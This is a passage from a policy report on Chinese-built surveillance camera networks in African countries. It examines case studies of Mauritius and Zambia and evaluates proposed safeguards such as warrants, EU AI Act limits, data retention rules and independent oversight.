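None of the four measures involves a street camera. The median project was worth $1.2 million, a tiny fraction of a national safe-city package. In Kampala, a project of about that size provided 20 cameras at ten points. Indonesia received the most, $391 million in total, so the data evidently don't include the Mauritian camera project at its full price. Carter and Carter think safe-city projects are "almost certainly" more likely to aid repression than IT training for students, which is plausible but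 can't be tested with their data.

There is less evidence that the technology makes repression cheaper. A national camera network costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and in Zimbabwe informers often cost less than technical surveillance. Cameras save money only if a government would otherwise spend more on watching people.

### Does it push democracies towards repression?

Beraja and colleagues found no consistent decline in election quality among mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Carter and Carter found no consistent effect of Huawei projects on digital repression in democracies.

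There could still be an effect. The estimate for social media monitoring in democracies is half the estimate for autocracies, and so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as in autocracies. An average can also hide exceptions. Carter and Carter name Zambia under President Lungu as one, because Huawei technicians allegedly helped his government track down opposition bloggers.

Further analysis found that democracies with an active civil society, working courts and free media were less likely to use Huawei technology for digital repression, which may explain why countries differ. Where these protections were weak, governments turned more to internet shutdowns and social media monitoring than to arrests or website blocking. The result helps identify the countries most at risk, but it doesn't establish which protection matters most.

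Beth Kerley's *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes how technology could change a democracy without anyone planning it. Kerley quotes a description of a utility meter that gives a company more accurate readings and also helps police detect "illegal" gatherings. She asks whether the authoritarian model "will come along for the ride" when other governments buy such systems. A democratic government could install traffic cameras that a less scrupulous successor could inherit.

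### Mauritius: a large network and a lost election

Mauritius is a good test because it has a long democratic record and, relative to its population, one of the largest camera networks in the study. It has about 1.26 million people and one smart camera for roughly every 300 residents.

Huawei made an unsolicited proposal for the Mauritius Safe City project in 2015. China Eximbank lent the money for the $455 million project. In *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, Kasenally (2022) calls the process "opaque, irregular" and a sign that democracy was already eroding. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's contract required the police and Mauritius Telecom to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions.

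Shinn (2023) summarises a paper that lists other signs of decline in the same period: arbitrary arrests of journalists, closures of some private radio stations, political use of the police and weaker oversight bodies. The paper says that the 4,000 cameras can recognise faces and number plates, although Huawei's description doesn't mention facial recognition. It reaches no conclusion about how the cameras would affect politics. Governments can close radio stations or arrest journalists without cameras, so these events aren't evidence of the cameras' effect.

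The clearest disputes over surveillance in Mauritius were about communications. In 2021 the telecommunications regulator proposed sending social media traffic through government-controlled servers. Kasenally reports that observers credit the plan's shelving to opposition from local and international groups. *Conscripting Communalism*, an article on surveillance and resistance in Mauritius, reports that in 2022 critics accused the government of letting representatives of the Indian state install interception equipment on an internet cable. If the accusation is true, the government's foreign partner was India, a rival of China.

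In October 2024, weeks before a general election in Mauritius, an anonymous account began publishing what appeared to be secretly recorded phone calls of politicians, journalists, police officers and diplomats. Pravind Jugnauth's government ordered internet companies to block social media until after the vote, but withdrew the order about a day later after a public outcry. On 10 November the opposition alliance led by Navin Ramgoolam won 60 of the 62 directly elected seats.

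The attempted block meets the definition of digital authoritarianism, as would politically motivated phone tapping. But the government had to back down from the block and then lost power, despite having more than 4,000 cameras. This fits Carter and Carter's finding about protections in democracies. The case is poor evidence that cameras keep governments in power, but it doesn't show that the network is harmless, because a government with more time or less opposition might use it differently.

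Ramgoolam's government isn't known to have removed the cameras, and the 2026 study counts 4,143 of them as of 2025, after it took office. Senegal's new government also kept its cameras. It is not publicly known whether Ramgoolam's ministers changed who can search the footage, which would matter more for critics than the number of cameras.

### Zambia: repression under two governments

Zambia's two most recent governments had different attitudes to Chinese surveillance projects, which makes another kind of comparison possible. Under Lungu, president from 2015 to 2021, democracy weakened and Chinese lending for digital projects grew. Li attributes 77% of recorded Chinese loan commitments for such projects in Zambia to Lungu's presidency.

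The purchases and the repression coincided, but the technology was less useful to Lungu than the spending suggests. By 2019–2020 the surveillance part of Smart Zambia, which was separate from the ZTE camera network, had stalled and covered only a few pilot zones. Officials had objected mainly to its cost and procurement, not to surveillance itself. allAfrica's *CPJ Joins Call for Zambian Authorities to Keep Internet On During Elections* (2026) reports that access to Facebook, Twitter and Instagram was cut off on election day in August 2021. Lungu still lost the election to Hakainde Hichilema.

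Hichilema's government cancelled the unspent part of Smart Zambia's second phase in 2022 to reduce its borrowing. If imported technology were the main cause of repression, the cancellation should have made Zambia freer. Zambia did become freer at first, but the improvement didn't last.

His government turned to two new cyber laws, passed in 2025. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2026) criticises them and reports that many people now censor themselves online. The Zambia Cyber Security Agency, whose leaders the president appoints, helped police investigate his critics. A journalist at the state broadcaster spent two weeks in prison under one of the laws, accused of recording a private conversation without consent. MISA also credits the government with repealing the crime of defaming the president and passing an access to information law, but says other laws and official silence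 have largely cancelled out these gains.

Most of the repression around Zambia's election of 13 August 2026 was not digital. Several politicians who had spoken out went to jail before the vote, and police killed a former minister in a raid on opposition figures after it, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Zambia* (2026). Official results gave Hichilema 60.49% and his main opponent, Brian Mundubile, 37.87%. On 24 August, just before the deadline for challenging the result, police sealed off the courts, according to allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026).

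Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026) accuses the police and army of forcibly disappearing, detaining and beating opposition supporters, lawyers, journalists and critics around the election. On 1 December the organisation reported that the authorities had shut down a planned civil society protest amid an apparent campaign to extend Hichilema's term.

No known published evidence links street cameras to any of these events. The 1,600 cameras that the 2026 study lists for Zambia may have helped police find people, if the cameras work. But sealing a courthouse doesn't require facial recognition, and the law used against the journalist was Zambian. The article *Smart for Whom?* includes Zambia among the fragile democracies that illiberal governments undermine with digital technology. Recent events support that concern more for the internet than for cameras.

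Zambia's government became more repressive after it cut back Chinese surveillance projects, and Mauritians voted out a government whose camera network was far denser than Zambia's. Two cases are too few to answer the question in general, but they suggest that leaders' aims and the strength of courts, elections and civil society matter more than the equipment.

### Is the "exporting authoritarianism" account overstated?

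The strongest version of this argument is that China is spreading its political system by selling its technology. Global Voices writes that tyranny in Africa once needed prisons, informants and secret police, but "more and more of it arrives as software". Zambia's crackdown, however, shows how much repression a government can still carry out with police and soldiers.

Like Gagliardone, Feldstein objects to the focus on China. *When It Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (Feldstein 2020) accepts that Chinese technology helps autocratic leaders stay in power, but argues that China isn't the only source of the problem. His later work, which Carter and Carter cite, describes governments that bought tools for digital repression and then had trouble using them. Li adds that researchers have paid less attention to how African politics shapes the projects.

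These objections weaken the claim that China is making African governments more like its own. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that Chinese products help governments that already want to repress people. Carter and Carter's results are fairly good evidence for that narrower claim.

Many of the account's promoters have a stake in it. The United States competes with China for influence and technology sales in Africa. A 2020 US Senate committee publication has a chapter on the export of digital authoritarianism, and CNAS (2023), a security research group in Washington, told Congress that China's model "is spreading". The same testimony described many of China's own surveillance systems as "fragmented and imperfect". The National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, published both Kerley's and Kasenally's essays.

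The US military's ADF Magazine made two errors that make the Chinese systems look worse. It reported that there is "no evidence" that smart-city systems reduce crime, when the study found no "compelling" evidence. It also gave the wrong date for Nigeria's purchase, which made the trade look newer and faster-growing than it is.

But African critics have raised similar concerns for their own reasons. Kasenally is a Mauritian academic writing about her own country, and the Mauritian newspaper L'Express published an article setting out the case against Huawei's role. The article traces the smart-city concept to the World Bank, which promoted it as a way to run cities more efficiently. Chinese companies and officials have an obvious interest in disputing the critics' concerns.

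The clearest sign of bias is that some accounts leave out American exports. The United States is the second-largest exporter of surveillance AI in Beraja and colleagues' full data set, with 215 deals to China's 250.

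## Which safeguards does the report propose, and would they work?

The 2026 study proposes regulating camera networks rather than dismantling them. Each proposal could prevent a real abuse, but almost all depend on someone outside the police being able to see how officers use the cameras. The table combines the study's recommendations, as reported by Ozibo and Biometric Update, with those Wakabi made to CIVICUS.

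| Safeguard | Abuse it could prevent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated law | Police using traffic cameras to follow critics | Narrow limits that also cover private cameras |
| Prior court warrant | Police putting an opponent on a watchlist | Judges who can refuse |
| Independent oversight body | Secret searches | Access to complete search logs |
| Transparency reports | Governments hiding how often a system errs | Figures that outsiders can check |
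| Open procurement | Kickbacks and inflated prices | Publication before anyone signs |
| Human rights impact assessment | Governments buying a system that does more harm than good | Power to stop the purchase |
| Limits on data retention | Police reconstructing someone's past movements | Automatic deletion, including of text records |
| Contract terms that keep data at home | Vendors or foreign states copying footage | Control over remote access |
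| Redress | Errors and abuse going uncorrected | People finding out that police tracked them |

### A law that limits what the cameras are for

The study recommends that countries pass a dedicated law before they install cameras. The law would define the permitted uses, who may collect the data and under what conditions.

Such a law could keep a system's purpose from gradually changing. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the study's section on Algeria, said officials had promised that the systems would tackle crime and manage traffic, but in practice they became mainly tools of the security forces, the African news site iAfrica reports. The law's list of permitted uses would have to be narrow, because one that included "public order" would permit almost anything. Under a narrow list, police could use a plate reader to find stolen cars but not to record who parks outside an opposition party's office.

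The law also has to cover cameras the state doesn't own. In 2022 New Orleans restricted police use of facial recognition to searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had nevertheless received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. Ugandan police said in 2020 that they were using both public and private cameras to find rioters, so a Ugandan law that covered only police cameras would leave the same gap.

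Britain's immigration enforcement agency has set technical rules for its own use of live facial recognition, including watchlist safeguards and accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). An African law could similarly require police to test a system on local faces before using it. This requirement would be better placed in law than in an agency's own rules, which the agency can relax.

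### What a warrant can and can't control

A warrant normally names a suspect and gives the reasons for suspicion, but a camera network scans everyone. Software looking for one man in a large city might check a million faces a day, or 30 million during a month-long warrant. A judge can't have grounds to suspect all those people, so requiring a warrant based on individual suspicion for every scan would in effect ban live facial recognition.

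According to Ozibo's summary, "surveillance activities" should require a prior warrant, but according to Biometric Update, only "certain kinds of monitoring" should. The narrower requirement is workable because a judge can control when the police single out a person.

| Police action | What a judge could specify | What the warrant would not control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a person to a watchlist | The person, the suspected crime and an end date | The scanning of everyone else |
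| Searching stored footage for a known person | The person, places and dates | The decision to record and keep the footage |
| Identifying an unknown face | The image, the crime and the database | False matches with innocent people in the database |
| Listing a car's past journeys | The number plate and the period | The recording of every other car |

The warrant requirement in the second row matters most for protesters. If police wanted to search last Saturday's footage for a woman who attended a lawful march, they would have to tell a judge what crime they suspected her of. The requirement wouldn't stop cameras from filming her, so a statute would still have to specify where cameras may be placed, when facial recognition may run and how soon the system must delete faces that don't match.

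Requiring a warrant for each watchlist entry would also limit the size of the list. If a judge reviewed every entry every 90 days and spent half an hour on each review, a watchlist of 1,000 people would need about 4,000 reviews a year, roughly the work of one full-time judge. A list of 10,000 would need about 12 judges. Stolen cars could reasonably be exempt, since tracking them reveals little about their owners' politics.

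Judges are a weak safeguard if they hear only from the police. In 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the country's interception law, partly because nobody represented the person under surveillance at the hearing and the state never had to tell that person afterwards. Police can also bypass the judge, as Kenyan security agencies allegedly did to get Safaricom's customer data. A camera system could make bypassing the judge harder if its software blocked every search that lacked a warrant number and kept a record that operators couldn't edit.

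### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. The ban has applied since February 2025. The exceptions are for:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
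- finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

A country that wants to use the exceptions needs its own detailed law. Each use then requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires the authorisation to be "express and specific", which rules out a standing permit for a whole city.

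This partly solves the warrant problem. The judge approves a search for particular people at a particular place and time, and accepts that the cameras will scan bystanders. A three-day search at a station with 20,000 passengers a day would involve about 60,000 scans, compared with 30 million for a month-long search across the city.

The rules still leave governments room to use the technology. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) covered a political dispute over facial recognition in Italy in July. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk to basic rights* (2026) reports that the country had switched on a live system by 1 October and that the EU's rights agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

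Searches of recorded footage face weaker limits. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the act distinguishes these searches from live identification, although the same software can do both. Police looking for a known suspect in old footage will be able to seek authorisation up to 48 hours after they start searching. They won't need authorisation to identify a suspect for the first time from evidence directly linked to a crime.

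EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, expected the rules on recorded footage to apply from about mid-2026 in its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. An amendment has since postponed them, along with other duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EDRi notes that countries may go further and ban biometric searches of recorded footage completely.

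An African government that copied only the EU's ban on live recognition would leave much of the problem unaddressed, because police also search recorded footage. Ugandan police said in 2020 that they were doing this after the riots. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for national security. Kenyan regulations treat police work as national security, so a similar exemption there could cancel the ban altogether.

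### Checks before a government buys

Wakabi wants governments to assess how a system would affect human rights before they introduce it. In the announcement carried by IPS, Wakabi also wants them to share the results with the public. The timing matters because a government that has signed a loan must repay it even if a later assessment finds the system harmful.

Seattle has a strong version of this rule. Before a city department acquires surveillance technology, it must report on the likely effects on privacy and civil liberties, hold community meetings and get the city council's approval, according to the Edgelands Institute (2024), which studies surveillance in cities. Members of the public can sue if the city breaks the rules. The procedure makes officials defend a purchase in public while they can still cancel it, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, since the council still approved new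 police street cameras in October 2024. None of the 11 governments followed a similar procedure.

Open procurement could expose an inflated price, a payment to a president's relative, or facial recognition in a project described as traffic control. But procurement rules alone aren't enough, since officials in Nigeria and Zambia reportedly signed deals with ZTE and Huawei without the required clearance. A rule that barred the finance ministry from paying without that clearance would be harder to ignore. Even then, a tied loan can exclude the competitors whose bids would show whether the price was fair.

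### Storing less data and keeping it at home

Police can't search deleted footage or records, so deletion is one of the few safeguards that would still work if a more repressive government took power. Time limits for deletion vary widely. New Hampshire requires police to delete most number plate readings within three minutes, while British police can keep theirs for a year. A city that recorded 1,000,000 sightings a day would hold about 2,100 at any time under New Hampshire's rule and 365 million under the British one.

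Short storage limits would stop detectives from tracing a killer's car back through the previous week, so a law might allow longer storage for footage that police have tied to a particular crime.

Biometric Update describes the recommendation as a limit on data retention "by technology providers". If it covers only those companies, it would not address the main danger, because the police usually hold the stored data. A limit should also cover the short text records of faces and number plates, which can show someone's movements even after the video is deleted.

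The study also recommends that contracts protect data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data, and restrict transfers abroad. Governments can enforce such rules when they want to. In 2017 Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined the phone company MTN about $8.5 million for running Rwandan services from Uganda.

But data stored locally can still be sent abroad. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. A contract would need to let the buyer approve and record each remote login, and the buyer would need engineers who could spot an unusual transfer. These terms would not protect a Rwandan critic who mainly fears the Rwandan police, because they restrict only foreign access.

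### Who would catch the police breaking the rules?

The study recommends an oversight body that is separate from government, the police and the judiciary. It would monitor surveillance, provide remedies and publish transparency reports. Separation from the judiciary is sensible, because judges shouldn't be the only people who check warrants that judges approved.

Inspectors could detect abuse by checking a random sample of searches. Suppose police run 10,000 searches a month and 1% are abusive. An inspector who checks 200 at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one abusive search. This works only if the log is complete, so the inspector also needs the right to visit the command centre unannounced and compare the log with the servers' activity.

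*Democratising spy watching* (2026), a book on eight southern African countries, finds that official bodies there typically lack the power and resources to review surveillance by intelligence agencies. Journalists, lawyers and campaigners do most of the oversight by challenging secrecy and publicising abuses, with mixed success. Kenya offers a more hopeful example of what an official body can find when it has access to evidence. Its police oversight authority discovered that someone had tampered with the cameras at the station where Albert Ojwang was held before he died.

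Useful transparency reports would include the size of the watchlist and the number of faces scanned, alerts, false alerts and arrests. London's Metropolitan Police publishes such figures. For the year to September 2025, it reported 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned, eight of them involving Black people. The police counted the errors themselves, but outsiders can use the figures to ask why most of the errors involved one group. No comparable figures are available for any of the 11 countries.

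Redress is possible where a regulator can rule against the police. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. After a digital rights group complained, the data protection authority ruled the police's actions unlawful, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. If police had filed the match without investigating, the person might never have known to complain. The law should therefore require police to notify people of a match once doing so can no longer damage an investigation.

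Even a favourable ruling may not change how officers behave. Roberts wrote in *Some African governments are spending millions to spy on their citizens* (Appropriating Technology) that, in the five countries in the 2023 study, nobody had been prosecuted or even demoted when courts found that security agencies had exceeded their powers.

### Could a new law make things worse?

Bulelani Jili warns that legal frameworks could themselves be dangerous. According to iAfrica, he notes that governments have often legalised surveillance of online activity through laws that ended up criminalising ordinary people for their posts. A government could also present its cameras as legitimate by claiming that they are regulated. In an earlier essay for DFRLab, he expressed alarm at the gap between the adoption of surveillance technology and "robust regulatory measures". The two positions are consistent, because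 a government can regulate surveillance with a law too weak to restrain anyone.

Zambia's 2025 cyber laws are a good example of what worries him. Legislation also carries a legal risk that his reported remarks don't mention. At present, someone challenging a camera network might win simply because no law authorises it. A law that permitted everything the police already do would remove that argument. The challenger would then have to show that the surveillance is unnecessary or disproportionate, which is harder.

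However, governments have installed cameras even without a law, and judges find it easier to enforce a written limit than a general right to privacy. Public debate can also improve a bad bill. In 2022 Botswana's government proposed to let investigators intercept communications without a warrant, but made significant concessions after critics objected.

A good test of any bill is whether it forbids something the police can do now. A bill that banned facial recognition by default, with a few exceptions, and expired after three years unless parliament renewed it would pass this test, but one that only gave the interior minister power to "regulate" cameras would not. Jili's objection is most persuasive for Egypt and Rwanda, where parliament and the courts are unlikely to restrain the security forces. In Kenya, where judges have twice stopped or limited a national identity scheme, a strict law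 would probably help.

### Would a ban be better?

The 2026 proposals would let a government keep its cameras if it obeyed the rules. The network wanted much more in 2023, when Roberts called for "the abolition of all rights-violating surveillance technologies" and for governments to spend the money on services such as health and education instead.

Abolition has the advantage of not relying on honest police, careful judges and a well-funded inspector. But it would save less than the headline $2 billion, because governments have already spent much of that money or owe it to Chinese banks. It would also remove ordinary cameras, which probably reduce some street crime. A country that hasn't bought a system yet can refuse one much more cheaply, as Malawi did.

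Banning only facial recognition looks like a better compromise. Nobody has shown that the technology prevents more crime than ordinary cameras, so the known downside is small, and a ban could help protesters a lot. Police would lose a useful way to identify some suspects, and they could still track cars unless the ban also covered storing number plate readings.

Police can also get around bans. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but officers later asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to The Washington Post. An African ban would have to cover requests to intelligence agencies, private companies and foreign police.

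A moratorium would suspend use until a government meets certain conditions. In 2021 the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for one on facial recognition in public spaces until authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards. Italy adopted a moratorium that year, with exceptions for law enforcement, but gave it a fixed end date, later extended to the end of 2025. A government has more reason to publish a law, an assessment and local error rates if the moratorium lasts until it does so than if it can wait for a fixed date.

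### Exporters, lenders, vendors and campaigners

Wakabi asks exporting states and donors to impose stricter controls on the sale and financing of surveillance tools. Roberts went further in 2023, proposing banning exports of technology used to violate human rights and sanctioning companies that supply known abusers, as governments do with illegal arms sales.

Western controls would have a limited effect on a market that Chinese companies dominate. The United States put Hikvision on a trade blacklist in 2019, which restricts what American companies can sell to Hikvision but doesn't stop it from selling to Zimbabwe. European institutions have also transferred surveillance technology to other countries themselves. Roberts reported in 2023 that the EU's ombudsman was investigating the EU's border agency and diplomatic service for failing to assess the human rights effects of these transfers.

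Lenders have more influence because they can withhold money. China Eximbank could release a loan in stages and make the later payments depend on a law and a published assessment. It has little obvious reason to do so, since its purpose is to promote Chinese exports. The West African Development Bank, which is financing Senegal's new police network, may be easier to persuade.

Vendors could ship systems with facial recognition turned off and with search logs that customers can't alter. Roberts considers self-policing by companies inadequate, and a vendor that refused a police request might lose the maintenance contract. So buyers or exporting states would have to require these features.

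Wakabi asks civil society groups to document abuses, raise awareness and give people legal and digital security help, and he wants donors to fund this work. The work is most dangerous where official checks are weakest. For the 2023 study, the network had to abandon its research on Egypt, Ethiopia, Algeria and Tunisia because of security risks to the researchers. Egypt and Algeria are both in the 2026 study.

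### Responses since March 2026

None of the 11 governments is known to have adopted the recommendations or replied to them publicly. The African Union, Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision aren't known to have replied publicly either. This doesn't necessarily mean that they all reject the proposals.

Some governments plan to expand surveillance instead. Algeria's interior minister wants to extend the country's camera network faster. Three months after the study appeared, Kenya announced its plan to link street cameras to identity photographs. Nigeria's parliamentary inquiry does address procurement, but it began before the study and mainly concerns what happened to the money.

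Kenya's new system, which was due by the end of 2026, is the most immediate test of the proposals. By early December the government wasn't known to have published an assessment of the system's risks.
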